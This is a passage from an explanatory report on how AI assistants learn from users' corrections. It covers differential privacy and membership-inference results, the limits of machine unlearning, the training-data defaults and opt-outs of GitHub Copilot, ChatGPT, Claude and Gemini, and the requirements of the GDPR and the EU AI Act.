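3. They add the changes together, along with random noise large enough to hide any single one.
4. They update the weights and add the step's privacy cost to a running total, which determines the final ε.

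If thousands of users correct the date of the Moon landing to 1969, their combined effect stands out clearly from the noise, but the diagnosis in one parent's letter does not. For a shared model, the result is much like waiting until several unconnected users make the same correction, and in both cases a correction made by only one expert is unlikely to be learned.

A differential privacy guarantee protects a user with many records much less if it treats each record as a separate entry than if it treats everything from one user as a single entry. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per letter, a parent who mentions the same diagnosis in ten letters has a guarantee of only ε = 10 for all of them together. Those letters could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If an entry is everything from one user, the guarantee covers all ten letters at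 once, but training needs more noise or more users to reach the same ε.

User-level differential privacy would defeat the purpose of a personal adapter, because it requires the adapter to be almost the same whether or not it was trained on the user's corrections. Record-level differential privacy, which limits the influence of each correction, could still help. An adapter could learn that the user deletes greetings, a habit visible in hundreds of edits, without learning much from a single letter about a diagnosis.

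Gboard's guarantee covers everything that one device contributes. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google's engineers report that they had released more than twenty such models. They state the protection as ρ, a related measure, with values between 0.2 and 2. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, ε ranges from about 4.5 to 15.6 across these models. The corresponding factors range from about 90 to nearly 6 million, so even the model with the lowest ε has a much weaker formal guarantee than ε = 1 would give.

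These factors are worst-case limits, however, and actual leakage can be far smaller. In experiments by Ran and colleagues, where the guarantee covered single records, even ε = 10 reduced the accuracy of every membership test to nearly chance. The table shows the best AUC for Llama 2 under several protections.

| Protection | News | Conversations | Medical questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | None |
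| Weight decay, which discourages large weights | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | Almost none |
| No adapter in two kinds of layer | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | Some loss of performance on medical questions |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.515 | Prediction error 5% to 19% higher |

Differential privacy also made training 7 to 31 times slower, and the team considers it impractical for this use. They recommend leaving the adapter out of the most revealing layers or using dropout, which switches off a random part of the adapter at each training step. Switching off 95% of the adapter lowered the AUC on news to about 0.61 with little loss of performance. Neither alternative guarantees privacy, so a better membership test might undo some of the benefit.

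Differential privacy can work at scale, as it does in Gboard, but Gboard's models are small and learn from millions of phones. An adapter trained on 10,000 examples has much less data to outweigh the noise that differential privacy adds. A provider could therefore reasonably use differential privacy for the shared model and rely on access controls for personal adapters.

### Deleting a correction

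The parent may later want the diagnosis removed. Removing it from a personal memory means deleting a note. Gemini, for example, lets users view, edit and delete a summary of what it has learned about them. But if the original chat remains in the log, the system may infer the same fact from it again. Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalization.

If a user with a personal adapter withdraws a correction, the provider can delete the adapter and train a new one on the remaining corrections. This completely removes that correction's influence from the adapter and takes fairly little compute. For a user who has made 400 corrections and withdraws one, the new adapter trains on 399.

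If a system learns every night, a correction may already have shaped later drafts by the time the user deletes it, and the user's reactions to those drafts are still in the log.

Corrections are hardest to remove from shared weights, because no particular weight holds the diagnosis. The only way to be certain it is gone is to retrain from a version that predates the correction, which for a large model is far too expensive to do for every request. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one affected, but this changes how they build the system and may make it less accurate.

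Researchers have also developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These methods can hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several of them and then compressed the models by storing each weight with less precision, a routine step before release. When the method was designed to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to remove before compression and 83% afterwards.

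For shared models, it is therefore better to limit the influence of users' data in advance than to remove it after training. A provider could hold new corrections for a few weeks before training on them, so that users have time to withdraw them. User-level differential privacy also helps because it limits how much the model depends on any one user's data, which leaves little to remove later.

### GitHub's change of policy

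Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub says it may use "Outputs accepted or modified by you", which this report counts as edits, along with prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise from training, along with repositories that belong to enterprise customers. It also says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only in storage. But Copilot has to read private code when the code's owner uses the assistant, and GitHub may train on what Copilot reads. A programmer who replaces a placeholder with a real password in a private project could therefore add the password to the training data, unless GitHub's filters for sensitive data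 catch it.

GitHub may also share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training, according to *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. A user's opt-out also applies to Microsoft.

GitHub's evidence that the data is useful comes from training on Microsoft employees' interactions. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but publishes no figures. Acceptance rate is also an incomplete measure because a model can raise it by making fewer suggestions, as Cursor's experience showed. And the result doesn't show how much individual users' data would add to the data GitHub already had from employees, who could be asked to take part.

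### Defaults in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The three best-known assistants also learn from individual users' conversations, with different settings and exceptions. The table describes personal accounts in late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | On | The user chooses when signing up | On |
| Effect of opting out | New conversations stay out of training | New and stored chats stay out of future training | Future chats stay out of training |
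| What a rating sends anyway | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The rating and up to 24 hours of chats |
| Other exceptions | Some security work; separate settings for voice and coding environments | Chats that safety software flags | Safety reviews |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Even when a user turns it off, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work, to strengthen its safeguards.

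In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans for permission to train on their conversations. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue. The company keeps data for five years if a user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. It presents training as a choice, while Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) counts Claude among the assistants that use conversations by default. Both descriptions have some basis. Users could refuse, but the switch in the 2025 pop-up was already on, so anyone who simply clicked "Accept" gave permission.

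When Gemini's "Keep activity" setting is off, Google still stores chats for 72 hours to run the service and protect users. Google says users' settings don't control whether it turns their chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

All three companies exclude most business customers or give them separate terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or its developer platform by default. Business customers' data is thus generally used for training only if they opt in, while individuals generally have to opt out to keep theirs from being used.

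**Ratings can override an opt-out from training**, and this exception matters most for corrections. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that pressing thumbs-down may release the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. A rating in Claude has a similar effect, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID. Gemini feedback can include uploaded files and data from connected apps, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

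A provider needs some context to understand a rating. But a parent who presses thumbs-down on a letter that mentions a diagnosis, because the letter was too formal, probably doesn't expect to be sharing the diagnosis as well.

**Opting out rarely undoes past training.** Anthropic is the most explicit about this in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* After a user opts out, it stops using their stored chats for future training, but their data stays in training runs that have already started and in models that are already finished. OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training, and GitHub stops collecting data once a user opts out. None of them offers to remove a user's influence from an existing model, which is unsurprising given how hard that is.

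### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For training on users' conversations, the two main options are consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw, and the company's "legitimate interest", which doesn't require asking first. A company can rely on legitimate interest only if its aim is lawful, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the aim.

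GitHub and Google both rely on legitimate interest to train on text in Europe. Google asks for consent before it uses voice recordings, which shows that asking is feasible when a company considers the data sensitive enough. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest alone isn't enough for information about health, religion and other protected subjects, and companies usually need explicit consent or another specific exception. The parent's correction contains health data about a child, but a provider can't know that until its software has examined the text.

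People can object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to any use of their data based on legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's rights. If the objection succeeds, the person can also demand erasure. If the use is based on consent, the person can withdraw it, but training done before the withdrawal remains lawful.

Whether erasure extends to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, either directly or through ordinary questions. The Board added that regulators could order a company that developed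 a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or even the model itself.

Results like those of Ran and colleagues could have legal weight, since they measure how much a model reveals about its training data. In practice, users can't count on having their data removed from a model. Anthropic says it makes every effort to respond to deletion requests, but warns that these rights are limited and that carrying out such requests in a training dataset is complex.

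The law may soon favor companies more clearly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other rules (summarized in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo, 2026). The EU's member states agreed on their own version on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, Council of the EU, 2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new article would state that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many companies already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

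White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization (replacing identifiers with codes). None of this is law yet, and the final text could still change. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027.

**Feedback loops.** The EU's AI Act addresses a different risk, that a system's errors will affect what it learns next. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

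A hiring tool that ranks applicants and learns from recruiters' corrections might rank people from one university too low. Recruiters may then never open those applications and so never correct the mistake. To comply, a developer might show recruiters some applicants from lower in the ranking, or test each update on a fixed set of applications. Article 43 also allows a system to keep learning without a new official assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and documented them.

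These duties don't apply to most writing and coding assistants because they are not high-risk, even though the loops described earlier can occur in any assistant that learns from its users. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed them.

### The dispute over collecting by default

The companies argue that everyone benefits when models learn from real use. GitHub expects more accurate and secure suggestions and better bug detection. OpenAI says that users' data improves its models' general abilities and safety. Anthropic says that such data also makes safety software less likely to flag harmless conversations.

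Another argument for collecting data by default is that volunteers are not representative of all users. If only enthusiasts agree to share their data, a model will learn mostly from them.

Critics object that users aren't given a real choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, accepts that more data tends to make AI tools more useful, but insists in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that users should always be able to opt out.

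The Austrian privacy group noyb goes further in *AI* (2026), calling the member states' position on the GDPR "digital expropriation" and saying that it creates massive loopholes for AI. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, warns in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

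Cursor's results suggest that a large provider can improve a product using its users' reactions, as companies claim. The published evidence for including users by default is weaker, because no company has published a comparison between a model trained on everyone who did not opt out and one trained only on people who agreed.

Such a comparison might favor asking users for consent. Users' reactions added little to BlenderBot 3's paid labels, and the variety of users matters as well as the amount of data. If only 5% of a service's 100 million users agreed, it would still have five million contributors. It could correct for some of the skew in who agrees by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of user. Collecting by default also skews the data, because people with confidential work are the most likely to opt out.

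Providers could also ask for consent when a user makes a correction. After the parent edits the letter, the assistant could show exactly which words it would keep and offer to share only the change in tone. If it asked about every edit, people would soon click without reading, so a provider might ask only when an edit seems useful to other users and software on the device finds nothing private in it. Under that rule, the assistant would ask about the Moon landing correction, but the parent's letter would stay on the phone.
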